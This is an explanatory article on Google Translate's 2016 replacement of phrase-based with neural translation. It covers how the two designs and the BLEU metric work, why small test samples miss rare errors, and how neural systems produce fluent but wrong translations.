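# Replacing a deployed AI system with a new architecture: what the switch in machine translation shows

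## How phrase-based and neural translation work, and how both were scored

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. For decades the leading method was statistical. A program used large collections of human translations to estimate which wording in one language best matched a wording in the other. In 2016 Google Translate began to replace its statistical system with a neural network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) reported that the new system cut translation errors by about 60% in Google's tests on isolated simple sentences.

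The switch from phrase-based to neural translation was an architecture replacement, in which a developer swaps a deployed system for one of a different design. A routine update, such as retraining a translator on newer text or adjusting its settings, changes the numbers inside the system but keeps its parts and the way they fit together, so the output tends to go wrong in familiar ways. A replacement changes the parts, so old errors may vanish and new ones may appear that nobody has built a test for. How likely this was in translation depends on how the two designs work.

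### The phrase-based system

A phrase-based system stores pairs of short word sequences, one in each language, with a probability for each pair. To build this phrase table, a program links individual words across each translated sentence pair, then collects every pair of sequences whose words link only to each other. The probability is the number of times the foreign sequence was paired with the English one, divided by the number of times the English one was paired with any sequence.

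These "phrases" need not be grammatical units. For example, German *es gibt* literally means "it gives" but is used to mean "there is", and neither is a grammatical unit. In *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003) tried keeping only grammatical phrases, which removed more than 80% of the pairs and made the translations worse. They also found that sequences of up to three words were enough for top performance.

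Moses, an open-source toolkit that became the standard research system, comes with a toy example that Koehn (2022), in *MOSES Statistical Machine Translation System User Manual and Code Guide*, works through. The input is *das ist ein kleines haus*. The toy table pairs *das ist* with "this is" at probability 0.8 and with "it is" at 0.2. The single word *das* pairs with "the" at 0.4 and with "this" at only 0.1. The program ranks possible translations by a product of four scores, each raised to a weight:

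score = φ(f|e)^w₁ × LM(e)^w₂ × D(e,f)^w₃ × W(e)^w₄

f is the foreign sentence and e is the English candidate. φ is the product of the table's probabilities for the phrases used. LM is a language model, which uses English text to estimate how probable the candidate is as English; the toy version uses three-word sequences. D is a penalty for translating the foreign words out of order, and W adjusts the length. For "this is a small house" the logarithms are −1.833 for the table, −27.091 for the language model and 0 for reordering. Length has weight zero by default, so the total is about −28.92.

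To find the best candidate, the program builds the English from left to right, each time choosing some untranslated foreign words, adding an English phrase for them and marking them as done. It keeps only the most promising partial translations at each stage. For the toy sentence, it generated 453 partial translations and discarded 272 of them early. When Koehn cut the number kept at each stage to one, it generated 29 and chose "this is a little house", which has a lower score. The search ends only when every foreign word is marked as done, so the program cannot skip a clause of the source, although an entry in the table can still be wrong.

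Both of the old system's well-known faults follow from this. Moses copies unknown words into the output unchanged, so if the table had no entry for *haus*, the result would be "this is a small haus", and readers could see which word was left untranslated.

The other fault is word salad, a nonsensical sentence in which each word is a plausible translation. Given *ein haus ist das* ("this is a house"), the toy system with its default weights produced "a house is the", because D does not penalize keeping the German order and "the" is the more likely entry for *das* in the table. Setting the reordering weight to zero gave "this is a house", but the same weights apply to every sentence, and a value that fixes this one may make others worse. Developers therefore tuned the weights on a held-out sample of text.

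### The neural system

Early neural translators also had trouble with unknown words, because their vocabularies were limited to 30,000 to 50,000 words. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, addressed this by splitting words into pieces. The procedure starts with single characters, merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text into a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. On a toy dictionary of *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, it produces the pieces *low* and *er*, which can be combined to write *lower*, a word not in the dictionary. Google used a similar method, with 8,000 to 32,000 pieces per system, that splits *feud* into *fe* + *ud*. Such a system can represent anything a user types, apart from very rare characters.

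A network called the encoder then turns the source sentence into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), one per piece. In Google's system, the encoder's bottom layer processes the sentence in both directions, so each vector also reflects the words around its piece.

A second network, the decoder, writes the translation one piece at a time. Before each piece, a component called attention works out which parts of the source matter most at that point. It compares the decoder's current state with each source vector x_t to get a relevance score s_t, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average:

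p_t = exp(s_t) / Σ exp(s), and a = Σ p_t x_t

The decoder uses this average and the pieces already written to compute a number for every piece in its vocabulary, then converts those numbers into probabilities with the same formula, known as softmax. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each conditional on the source and on the pieces before it. Much like the phrase-based search, the system extends a few partial translations at a time until the decoder produces an end-of-sentence symbol.

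The design has no built-in way to leave a gap because the softmax step takes the exponential of each of the decoder's numbers, which is always positive, and scales the results to sum to one across the vocabulary, with no outcome for "nothing in the training text covers this". Take a vocabulary of three pieces. If the decoder's numbers are 5, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. In the second case the network has almost no basis for a choice, yet the first piece is still the most probable and can go into the translation looking exactly as it would in the first case.

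Nor does anything force the decoder to deal with the whole source. The end marker is one more option in the vocabulary, and it can win too early. Wu and colleagues listed this among the known weaknesses of neural translation and added a coverage penalty to the score of each finished candidate:

cp = β × Σ_i log(min(Σ_j p_ij, 1))

The inner sum is the total attention that source piece i received over the whole translation. A total of one or more adds no penalty, and a total of 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.3 times β. Together with a correction for length, the penalty raised BLEU, the standard automatic score, from 30.3 to 31.4 on an English–French development set. The penalty only discourages the system from neglecting source words, whereas the phrase-based search required it to cover every one. A word can also receive attention without its meaning appearing in the translation.

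A neural system can still copy a word it has never seen, piece by piece, and often does, but this is a habit it learns from training examples. Knowles and Koehn (2018), in *Context and Copying in Neural Machine Translation*, inserted names into English sentence templates and translated them into German. Names that were new to the system and should have stayed unchanged were generally copied correctly in more than 80% of cases. They then sampled 200 failures with such names. The system had altered the name in 102, as when *Bishnu* became *Bischnu*, and dropped it in 24. Of 60 further cases, about three quarters were substitutions, with a different, fluent word in place of the name. In an example with a name that was rare rather than new, *Halle* became *Dublin*. A reader who has only the translation has no reason to question "Dublin", but would notice "haus" in an English sentence.

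In early English–German tests by Sennrich and colleagues, the better subword system beat a neural system with a back-off dictionary on rare words, scoring 41.8 to 36.8 on a measure of word accuracy. It did worse on words absent from the training data, scoring 33.6 to the dictionary system's 36.8.

### Fluency, adequacy and BLEU

Translation researchers describe these errors in terms of fluency and adequacy. Fluency is how natural and grammatical a translation reads in the target language, and a person can judge it without looking at the source. Adequacy is how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps, and judging it requires the source or a reliable translation of it. "A house is the" is mainly a fluency error, while "Dublin" for *Halle* is purely an adequacy error. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) found that on text unlike the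 training data, statistical output was mostly adequate but not fluent, while neural output was mostly fluent but not adequate. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) had already identified unfamiliar conditions as a common factor in the problems of neural translation.

Human ratings of either quality are slow and expensive. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed an automatic substitute that compares a system's output with one or more human reference translations. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it computes a precision p_n: the share of the output's sequences that also occur in a reference. A word earns credit only as often as a single reference contains it, so "the the the the the the the" scores 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat". The four precisions then combine as

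BLEU = BP × exp(¼ (log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄))

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output's length c exceeds the reference length r, and e^(1−r/c) otherwise. The BLEU score runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

In an invented example, the reference translation is "the patient must not take this medicine with food". Output A is "the patient must take this medicine with food", and output B is "this medicine should not be taken by the patient with meals".

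| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| B | 6/11 | 2/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 1 | 0 |

A reverses the instruction and scores 0.61. B keeps the meaning and scores zero, because a single zero precision wipes out the product.

Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU would score single sentences unreliably in this way, so they meant it for whole test sets. They argued that quirks of wording cancel out when the same measure is applied to every system. On 500 sentences, BLEU ranked three commercial systems and two human translators in the same order as human judges did. They also linked matches of single words to adequacy and longer matches to fluency. Adequacy and fluency seemed to diverge in their human ratings. English speakers who rated readability and fluency found one human translator clearly better than the other, while bilingual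 raters, who could check the Chinese source, saw no reliable difference.

BLEU's stated purpose was to let developers check the effect of daily changes to a system. The Moses team used it for this kind of routine update, running about two weeks of full-scale experiments before each release to make sure the score had not dropped. The hope that quirks cancel out is reasonable when comparing two versions of one design, but much less so when comparing two designs that fail differently.

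Even within phrase-based translation, BLEU could reward a system for hiding the words it couldn't translate. Koehn notes that deleting unknown words instead of copying them improves BLEU for a pair such as Chinese and English, but warns that this misleads human readers. The score improves because a Chinese word left in the output matches nothing in an English reference and lowers every n-gram precision that includes it. When Google's engineers trained their neural system further to raise BLEU directly, the score rose but human ratings did not improve.

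### Why AI safety writers cite the switch

In a 2022 essay, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used translation as an example of how growth in scale can change a technology in kind. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988, once computers could store and process millions of sentences. More computing power and data later let neural networks overtake phrase-based systems, and most of the engineering behind the older systems was no longer useful. Researchers then began adapting large general-purpose language models to translate. Steinhardt dates the shift caused by cheap storage to about 1995 and the one caused by computing power to about 2015. He adds two more from 2020 and 2021 that concern language models and network training. Because the gaps between shifts are shrinking, he expects more of them, and he concludes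 that forecasters who only extend measured trends will keep missing them. He would give conceptual reasoning about future systems far more weight than the field does, perhaps half.

One commenter objected that people discovered every shift on the list through ordinary empirical work. The commenter argued that the examples show at most that such shifts are hard to predict, and give no evidence that philosophical reasoning predicts them better. Steinhardt replied that he had not claimed philosophical reasoning was better, only that the two approaches have different strengths. He also concedes that his list may suffer from selection and recency bias.

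The objection succeeds against the stronger reading of the essay. Scale also explains less of the change in translation than the essay's summary suggests. Neural systems trailed the best phrase-based ones on very large datasets because they were slow, handled rare words badly and skipped parts of the source. Closing the gap took subword pieces, attention and specialised chips, along with more data. The essay still supports the modest claim that a very different method can replace an existing one within a few years, without the old method's trend lines showing it. That gives a developer about to make such a swap reason to doubt tests written around the old system's errors.

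## Google Translate's switch to neural translation in 2016

### Building the replacement

At the start of 2016 Google Translate ran on a phrase-based system that hundreds of engineers had worked on for ten years, and its quality had improved only slowly over the last four. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016), a report for the New York Times Magazine, followed the project that replaced it. In February Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google Brain, the company's neural network research group, proposed a neural system to Macduff Hughes, the director of Translate. Hughes guessed it might take three years, but Dean thought they could do it by the end of the year.

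A month later the two groups compared their systems on English to French. The neural system scored seven BLEU points higher, and Hughes said the Translate team had not gained half as much in four years. To check that the gain was not specific to the metric, they also had bilingual people rate the systems' translations of the same sentences side by side. The neural translations averaged 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6, roughly what the old system had gained over its lifetime. Hughes suspended all projects on the old system in mid-March. The new one was still far from usable, because in February it had needed ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence.

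Much of the work that followed went into making the system faster. The Translate team inserted fake delays for a small share of users and found that people noticed when a translation took eight times as long as usual but not when it took five times as long. Chips that Google had designed for neural networks made the system fast enough. The training text consisted mostly of complete sentences of moderate complexity, but many people use the service for what Lewis-Kraus calls "weird little shards of language", so the engineers also had to adapt the network to that kind of input.

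The developers also met a kind of failure that was unlikely in the old system, because its search had to cover every source word. One day during development, a model began to leave out every number in the sentences it translated, for no apparent reason. At that stage, at least 20 people at a time were running experiments and checking the results.

### September: Chinese to English

On 7 September 2016 Google gave the neural system to 10% of the people translating from Chinese to English, without telling them. This was a staged rollout, in which a new system is released to a growing share of users while the old one can still be restored. Hughes told Lewis-Kraus that the team wanted to make sure it worked before calling it a new system. Ideally, he said, Twitter would be full of people asking whether others had seen how good Google Translate had become.

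Le and Schuster (2016) announced in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* on 27 September that the neural system was handling all Chinese-to-English translation in Google Translate's mobile and web apps, about 18 million translations a day. They wrote that it still made errors a human translator would never make, such as dropping words, mistranslating proper names and rare terms, and translating each sentence without considering the rest of the paragraph.

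Examples of all this appeared the same day in *Google Translate is even better now*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log by Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese who edited *The Columbia History of Chinese Literature*. Mair had received two letters about the book from Beijing journalists, and he posted the new system's English versions without corrections. They were readable, and several commenters were impressed. But the book had become a history of Chinese literature "in Colombia", because Columbia and Colombia are written with the same characters in Chinese. The book's Chinese publisher was "Nova Publishing" in one letter and "Rising Star Publishing House" in the other. One journalist, who had studied in a university's Chinese department, became "a Chinese student", which is good English, so only someone with the original letter could tell that it was wrong.

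### November: eight more languages

Google released the next stage to the public before announcing it. Late on a Friday night in early November, Jun Rekimoto, a professor of human-computer interaction at the University of Tokyo, saw posts saying that Google Translate had suddenly improved. According to Lewis-Kraus, Rekimoto used it to translate a Japanese version of the opening of Hemingway's "The Snows of Kilimanjaro" into English, posted the result beside the original and asked readers to guess which one a machine had written. The neural system's last sentence was "No one has ever explained what leopard wanted at that altitude." A day earlier, the old system would have begun that sentence with "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude". By dawn, Google Translate was the top trend on Japanese Twitter.

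*Google翻訳が進化* ("Google Translate evolves"), a news item published by the Japanese site ねとらぼ on 12 November 2016, presumed that the change came from the system Google had described in September. The writer tried a few English passages and found the Japanese much less unnatural than before, but the translations still had errors. In his Hiroshima speech, Barack Obama said that mankind "possessed the means to destroy itself", but the Japanese said only that mankind had the means to destroy. Another translation turned Donald Trump's "upset victory" into an angry one.

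The same item described a famous failure of the old system, which two years earlier had translated a Japanese phrase meaning roughly "goodbye, my beloved" as "Episode 78". The new system gave "Good bye, my love". The earlier failure shows that phrase-based systems could also produce clean English unrelated to the source, presumably when the training data had paired a phrase with the wrong text.

Four days after Rekimoto's discovery, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented the change in London. Google's *Found in translation* listed French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, each to and from English. Together they covered more than 35% of Google Translate queries and the native languages of about a third of the world's population. Businesses could use the neural system the same day through Google's paid cloud service. Google described the gain as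 larger than that of the previous ten years combined, which matches the 0.4-point rating gain from March. Its goal was to convert all 103 languages. Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese followed in early 2017. Google's announcement of them, *Higher quality neural translations for a bunch more languages*, said that people from Brazil to Turkey to Japan had "discovered" the November improvement.

Some people noticed a difference without knowing the cause. In *Machine Learning Has Transformed Google Translate*, a writer for the American magazine Mother Jones recalled running a Chinese website through the service in December and finding the English surprisingly good. The writer put this down to coincidence, or to not having used the service for a while, and learned the real reason from Lewis-Kraus's article. Google could learn from Twitter and casual use that translations read better, but it was much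 less likely to learn that a meaning was wrong, because most people use a translator for languages they cannot read.

Readers commenting on *Google Translate switches to Neural Machine Translations*, a report on the technology blog gHacks, complained that they could no longer click on a word or phrase and pick a different translation. One had used the service for four years in bilingual work and was looking for a replacement. The old system could take these alternatives from its phrase table. The neural network has no such table, which is probably why the option disappeared. Some users recovered the alternatives by putting each phrase on its own line and joining the results afterwards, but this removed the sentence context that made the new system better.

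### What the "60% fewer errors" figure measured

The public evidence for the switch was the paper by Wu and colleagues, which Google released in the same week as the September announcement. For each translation direction, the team randomly sampled 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news websites. Bilingual raters scored three translations of each sentence, one from Google's phrase-based system, one from the neural system and one from a person fluent in both languages. Scores ranged from 0 for complete nonsense to 6 for a perfect translation. A score of 4 meant the translation kept most of the meaning but might have some grammar mistakes, and a score of 2 meant it missed significant parts.

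The first three columns of numbers below are the average ratings, and the fifth is the improvement Wu and colleagues reported. The gain and the last column can be calculated from the averages.

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gain | Gap to human closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 0.543 | 87% | 49% |
| English → French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 0.363 | 64% | 34% |
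| English → Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 0.559 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish → English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 0.315 | 63% | 28% |
| French → English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 0.297 | 83% | 31% |
| Chinese → English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 0.569 | 60% | 25% |

The 60% in the paper's abstract condenses these improvements into one number, and Le and Schuster gave a range of 55% to 85%. Nobody counted errors to get these figures. Each one is the share of the rating gap between the old system and the human translators that the new system closed:

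share = (neural − phrase-based) / (human − phrase-based)

For English to Spanish, the "error reduction" is (5.428 − 4.885) / (5.504 − 4.885) = 0.543 / 0.619, or about 87%. Mike Schuster, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this reading in *Hyperbolic experts weigh in on Google Neural Translate*, a round-up by the translation industry news site Slator. A system that made as many mistakes as its predecessor, but milder ones, would also show an "error reduction" on this measure.

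The ratio can mislead in other ways. French to English has the second-highest ratio in the table but the smallest gain in points, because the old system was already close to the human score. With so small a gap, a slight change in the human score changes the ratio a lot. If raters had scored the human French-to-English translations 0.1 points higher, the ratio would have dropped from 83% to 65%. The human translations were also a modest standard, averaging only 4.636 out of 6 for Chinese to English. Measured against a perfect score, the new system closed between a quarter and a half of the gap.

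Wu and colleagues acknowledged that raters, though fluent in both languages, did not always understand a sentence well enough to judge its translation, and that the sentences were relatively simple and stood alone. A commenter on Mair's post added that the paper did not report how many raters took part, how well they agreed, or whether the human translators were professionals.

In Slator's round-up, Rico Sennrich of the University of Edinburgh, whose group developed the subword method, agreed that the neural system was substantially better than Google's old one. But he objected to the paper's subtitle, "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation", because he thought it raised wrong expectations. Schuster defended the paper's wording as accurate in the same round-up, but complained to Lewis-Kraus about headlines calling the translations indistinguishable from human ones. He described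 the system as "much better than it was before, but not as good as humans". Microsoft went further in 2018 and claimed parity with human translators on Chinese–English news.

The average ratings improved by far more than chance could explain. Wu and colleagues reported no margins of error, but if the difference between two ratings of the same sentence typically varies by about one point, the standard error of the average gain over 500 sentences is 1/√500, or about 0.045. The smallest gain in the table, 0.297, is more than six times that.

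### Warnings in the same paper

Training for BLEU failed to improve human ratings in a test on English–French translation. Wu and colleagues started with a system that had learned by imitating human translations and trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out translations and is rewarded according to an automatic score, here a close relative of BLEU that works on single sentences. They combined eight networks with the further training, and separately eight without it, and had people rate the output of both combinations on 500 sentences from a public test set of news. The raters also scored a human translation and the output of a University of Edinburgh phrase-based system.

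| System | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based (Edinburgh) | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human | – | 4.82 |

After reinforcement learning, BLEU rose by 0.81 and the human rating fell by 0.02. The paper suggests that 500 sentences may be too few, that the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, or that BLEU may not match quality as people see it. In the same table, moving from the phrase-based to the neural system raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At roughly that ratio, another 0.81 BLEU points should have raised the rating by about 0.14, three times the standard error estimated above, so 500 sentences would probably have shown it. The mismatch between BLEU and perceived quality is therefore the more likely reason, although the ratio may differ when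 both systems are neural. Google left reinforcement learning out of the models it tested on production data.

The paper prints five sentences from this test with their ratings. In three of them, the neural translation scored 6 and the phrase-based one 2 or 3. The other two are negative flips, inputs that the old system handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. One is an English sentence about a politically fragile country where recent events had "unnerved foreign investors and locals". The phrase-based system translated "unnerved" as *inquiété* (worried), and raters gave the translation 5. The neural system produced smoother French but used *attiré* (attracted), which turned a warning into good news, and raters gave it 2.

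BLEU could not have distinguished *inquiété* from *attiré*, because neither matches the verb in the human reference, *ébranlé* (shaken).

In the second flip, the source sentence was "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry". The neural system translated "dog walker" as "dog sled" and scored 2. The phrase-based system scored the maximum of 6, although Wu and colleagues noted that its translation had grammatical mistakes and changed the meaning. They included the example to show that human ratings have problems too.

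Five chosen examples cannot show how often such flips happened. The paper also left particularly difficult cases, and anything longer than a single sentence, to future work. Google released the system to all Chinese-to-English users before that work was done, and they could translate more than simple sentences from Wikipedia and the news. Later tests on unfamiliar kinds of text found many more errors that read fluently.

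### What outside comparisons could add

Independent researchers' comparisons of the two designs had already supported the switch. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster summarise several of these studies in the paper discussed below. At the 2016 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems, neural systems were entered in 9 of the 12 translation directions. Human judges ranked them first in four and tied for first or second in the other five. Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues found that neural systems had higher BLEU scores in 30 translation directions on United Nations documents.

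Bentivogli and colleagues (2016) sorted the corrections that professional translators had made to English–German output from neural and phrase-based systems. The neural system needed less correction overall and made far fewer errors in word choice, word endings and word order. Its quality fell faster than the phrase-based system's as sentences grew longer, although it stayed ahead. *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation* (Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) compared the best systems of each kind from the nine WMT directions and found an even steeper decline with length. Bentivogli's result was already known when Google launched, since one of the experts in Slator's round-up cited it. A test on simple, isolated sentences was poorly suited to detecting the decline on longer ones.

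In the round-up, Juan Alonso of the company Lucy Software said that users of machine translation complained of problems including inconsistent terminology, omitted words and extra material. He said it remained to be seen whether the neural approach would fix these on real-life texts. Another expert, Joss Moorkens of Dublin City University, reported from an unfinished study that people clearly preferred neural output for several kinds of educational text, but that it was not necessarily quicker to correct.

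The first outside test to include Google's live neural system came a few months later. For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017), Isabelle, Cherry and Foster wrote 108 short English sentences, each with one feature that French expresses differently. For example, "John misses Mary" has to become *Mary manque à John*, with the names swapped. Three bilingual speakers answered one yes-or-no question per translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and were unanimous on almost 90% of the outputs. The team downloaded Google's translations in December 2016, and 68% of them passed, the best result of the four systems tested.

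The other three systems were the team's own, and their BLEU scores were a poor guide to their results on the hard sentences. The two phrase-based versions differed by 2.3 BLEU points but by only one percentage point on the hard sentences. The better of them trailed the neural system by 21 percentage points on the hard sentences but by only 0.4 BLEU points, so BLEU alone would have suggested that the change of design hardly mattered.

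Isabelle and colleagues chose the test sentences partly from their knowledge of where phrase-based systems fail, and with two exceptions used only words that occurred at least 100 times in their training data. The raters judged only the targeted feature, so a translation could pass despite a mistake elsewhere. The 68% result is good evidence that the neural system had overcome many of its predecessor's weaknesses in grammar, but the test mostly did not cover wrong names, mistranslated rare terms and invented content, which are errors neural systems are prone to.

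### What 500 sentences can miss

A random sample of 500 sentences is large enough to compare averages but too small to find rare errors. Suppose a new system makes some serious error, such as reversing a warning, in one sentence out of every 1,000. The chance that the sample contains no example of it is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The chance that it contains two or more, which might lead someone to suspect a pattern, is only 9%.

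If testers find no cases of an error in 500 sentences, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, because at that rate 5% of samples that size would contain none. A common rule of thumb estimates this upper limit by dividing three by the sample size. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of an error that occurs once in 1,000 sentences, testers need about 3,000 sentences.

| True error rate | Chance that 500 sentences contain no case | Sentences needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
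|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 98% | about 60,000 |

Google's six translation directions have 3,000 sentences in total. The full set would help reveal an error that every language pair shares, but a fault in one direction could appear in only 500 of the sentences.

The average rating would not reveal such an error either. If one translation in 1,000 drops from a score of 5 to 0, the average falls by 0.005, about a sixtieth of the smallest gain in Google's table. The neural French-to-English system could have produced complete nonsense for one sentence in 18, with its other scores unchanged, and still matched the old system's average.

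At 18 million Chinese-to-English translations a day, an error that appeared in one of every 1,000 translations would occur 18,000 times a day. The 10% stage of the rollout processed enough text to produce many such errors, but only people who could check the translations against the source would have recognised them.

*SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) measured error rates with programs that flag specific mistakes, such as a changed unit or currency. The researchers narrowed the rules until nearly everything the programs flagged was a genuine mistake. In January 2021 they translated 100,000 English sentences into German with the paid services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Across seven kinds of error, the programs flagged 318 of Google's translations, 25 of Microsoft's and 54 of Amazon's. One of Google's changed six feet to six metres in an instruction to students to stay apart.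 These counts are minimums because the programs let doubtful cases pass. Even at Google's rate, a sample of 500 sentences would contain only one or two flagged errors in total.

Five of Microsoft's 25 cases were hallucinations, meaning output with content detached from the source text. In one, a sentence fragment about a sports team came out as the German headings for the links and references in a Wikipedia article. *xCOMET* (2023), a paper on automatic error detection, cites the five cases as evidence that hallucinations are extremely rare in good systems for widely used languages. Per sentence, that is true, since the rate is about one in 20,000. A test of 500 sentences would have a 98% chance of containing none, and a test of 3,000, about the size of a standard test set, would have an 86% chance. At the same rate, 18 million translations a day would include about 900 hallucinations.

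Raunak and colleagues also trained English–German systems on the same data with and without the usual cleaning, which removes badly matched sentence pairs. The system trained on uncleaned data had the higher BLEU score on the standard test set. But when they ran both systems on a million sentences and checked the output with their error-flagging programs, the system trained on cleaned data left out content and hallucinated significantly less often. A developer who relied on BLEU would therefore have released the system that made more of these errors.

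## Fluent hallucination, and how old and new systems fail on the same text

The hallucination rates above came from ordinary sentences in English and German, a pair with plenty of training data. Rates are far higher on out-of-domain text, meaning text of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles of Johns Hopkins University compared the two designs on such text in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, seven months after Google's November launch.

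### Training on one kind of text and testing on another

Koehn and Knowles used five collections of German text with English translations: European Union law, documents about medicines, software text, the Koran and film subtitles. They trained a phrase-based system and a neural one on each collection, then tested every system on held-back sentences from all five. The neural systems were smaller than Google's but had the same basic design.

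On new medical sentences, the neural system trained on medical text scored 39.4 BLEU and the phrase-based one 43.5. On legal text the same two systems scored 3.9 and 10.2. Most of the output at either score is useless, but the neural system had lost nine tenths of its score and the phrase-based system about three quarters. Averaging the published scores gives a similar picture for most of the other collections:

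| Trained on | Neural, same kind of text | Phrase-based, same kind of text | Neural, average of the other four | Phrase-based, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 | 34.4 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Medical | 39.4 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Software | 42.1 | 39.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Koran | 15.9 | 18.8 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Subtitles | 25.9 | 22.1 | 8.6 | 12.4 |

On familiar text the two designs scored nearly the same, averaging 30.9 for neural and 31.7 for phrase-based. On unfamiliar text the averages were 3.9 and 6.8, and the phrase-based system scored higher in 17 of the 20 combinations. The five collections differ from each other much more than, say, news and parliamentary debates do, so a general translator would rarely encounter differences this large.

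The outputs differed in kind as well as in score. All the systems translated the subtitle *Schaue um dich herum*, which means "Look around you":

| Trained on | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medical | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
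| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |

The phrase-based system left German words in the output in three of its four failures, all except "And you see", so the reader could see that something was wrong. Of the neural failures, "Sughum gravecorn" is plainly nonsense, but "Take heed of your own souls" is good English in the style of the training text. Koehn and Knowles were particularly worried about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign document, because those readers would take such a sentence at face value.

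A sixth pair of systems, trained on all five collections together, got the subtitle right. The neural system scored higher than the phrase-based one on medical text and subtitles, level with it on the Koran, and lower on law and software. Training on all five collections instead of software text alone lowered the neural system's software score from 42.1 to 35.3 and raised the phrase-based system's from 39.8 to 44.7. Subtitles made up about 72% of the combined words and software text 2%, so the neural system had probably adapted to film dialogue. When Müller and colleagues repeated the exercise two years later, they used a newer neural design and cut the subtitles to a million sentence pairs so that they would not dominate the training data. Their neural system beat the phrase-based one on all five kinds of text, including software, where it scored 44.7 against 31.9.

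### Rare words, missing words, data and length

The other experiments in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* used larger systems and ordinary news text, and the neural system often did better. Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a phrase-based German–English system that had the same BLEU score, 34.5, on a 2016 news test. The neural system correctly translated 60.1% of the words it had never seen in training, and the phrase-based system 53.2%. For words seen exactly once, the figures were 52.2% and 48.6%.

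Some of this advantage came from the neural system's ability to build words from pieces. It translated the unseen adjective *choreographiertes* as "choreographed", while the phrase-based system copied the German word. But it also split *einkesselte*, a verb that here means the police closed in on someone, into four pieces and produced "police stabbed him". The phrase-based system produced "police einkesselte him", which is a worse sentence but more useful to a reader who wants to know what the police did, because they can look up the missing verb in a dictionary.

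Koehn and Knowles also used a separate program to link German words to their English counterparts and count the German words that had none. Out of 64,379 words, the neural system had dropped an estimated 3,769 (5.9%) and the phrase-based system 2,274 (3.5%). The phrase-based system can drop a word when an entry in its table leaves it out. Some German words need no English equivalent, so not every drop is an error. Still, the neural system left out about two thirds more words than the phrase-based system, though their BLEU scores were nearly the same.

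One experiment compared neural and phrase-based English–Spanish systems trained on fractions of a 386-million-word collection. With 1/1024 of it, about 400,000 words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. With 24 million words, the neural system led 25.7 to 24.7, and with all the data it led 31.1 to 28.4. It also beat a phrase-based system with an extra language model built from two billion words, which scored 30.4.

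Translations of the headline "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" show what too little data does to a neural system. With the smallest sample, the Spanish meant "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination", which is grammatical but unrelated to the source. With 6 million words, the translation was nearly perfect, except that "Republican" became "Syrian". The second error is harder to catch because the rest of the translation is right.

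*Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (2019) later overturned the data-size result. It attributed the neural systems' poor results to settings suited to large collections. With settings adapted to small collections, the neural system beat the phrase-based one when trained on as few as 100,000 words, less than a hundredth of what Koehn and Knowles had found necessary.

The neural English–Spanish system was better than the phrase-based system on sentences of up to about 60 word pieces and worse on longer ones. Above 80 pieces it fell far behind because its translations were too short, at 0.859 of the expected length against 1.024 for the phrase-based system. In a phrase-based system, keeping more partial translations at each step of the search usually improves the result or leaves it unchanged. In the neural systems, quality peaked at between 4 and about 30 partial translations,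 depending on the language pair, then fell, mainly because the wider search found shorter translations to which the network assigned a higher probability.

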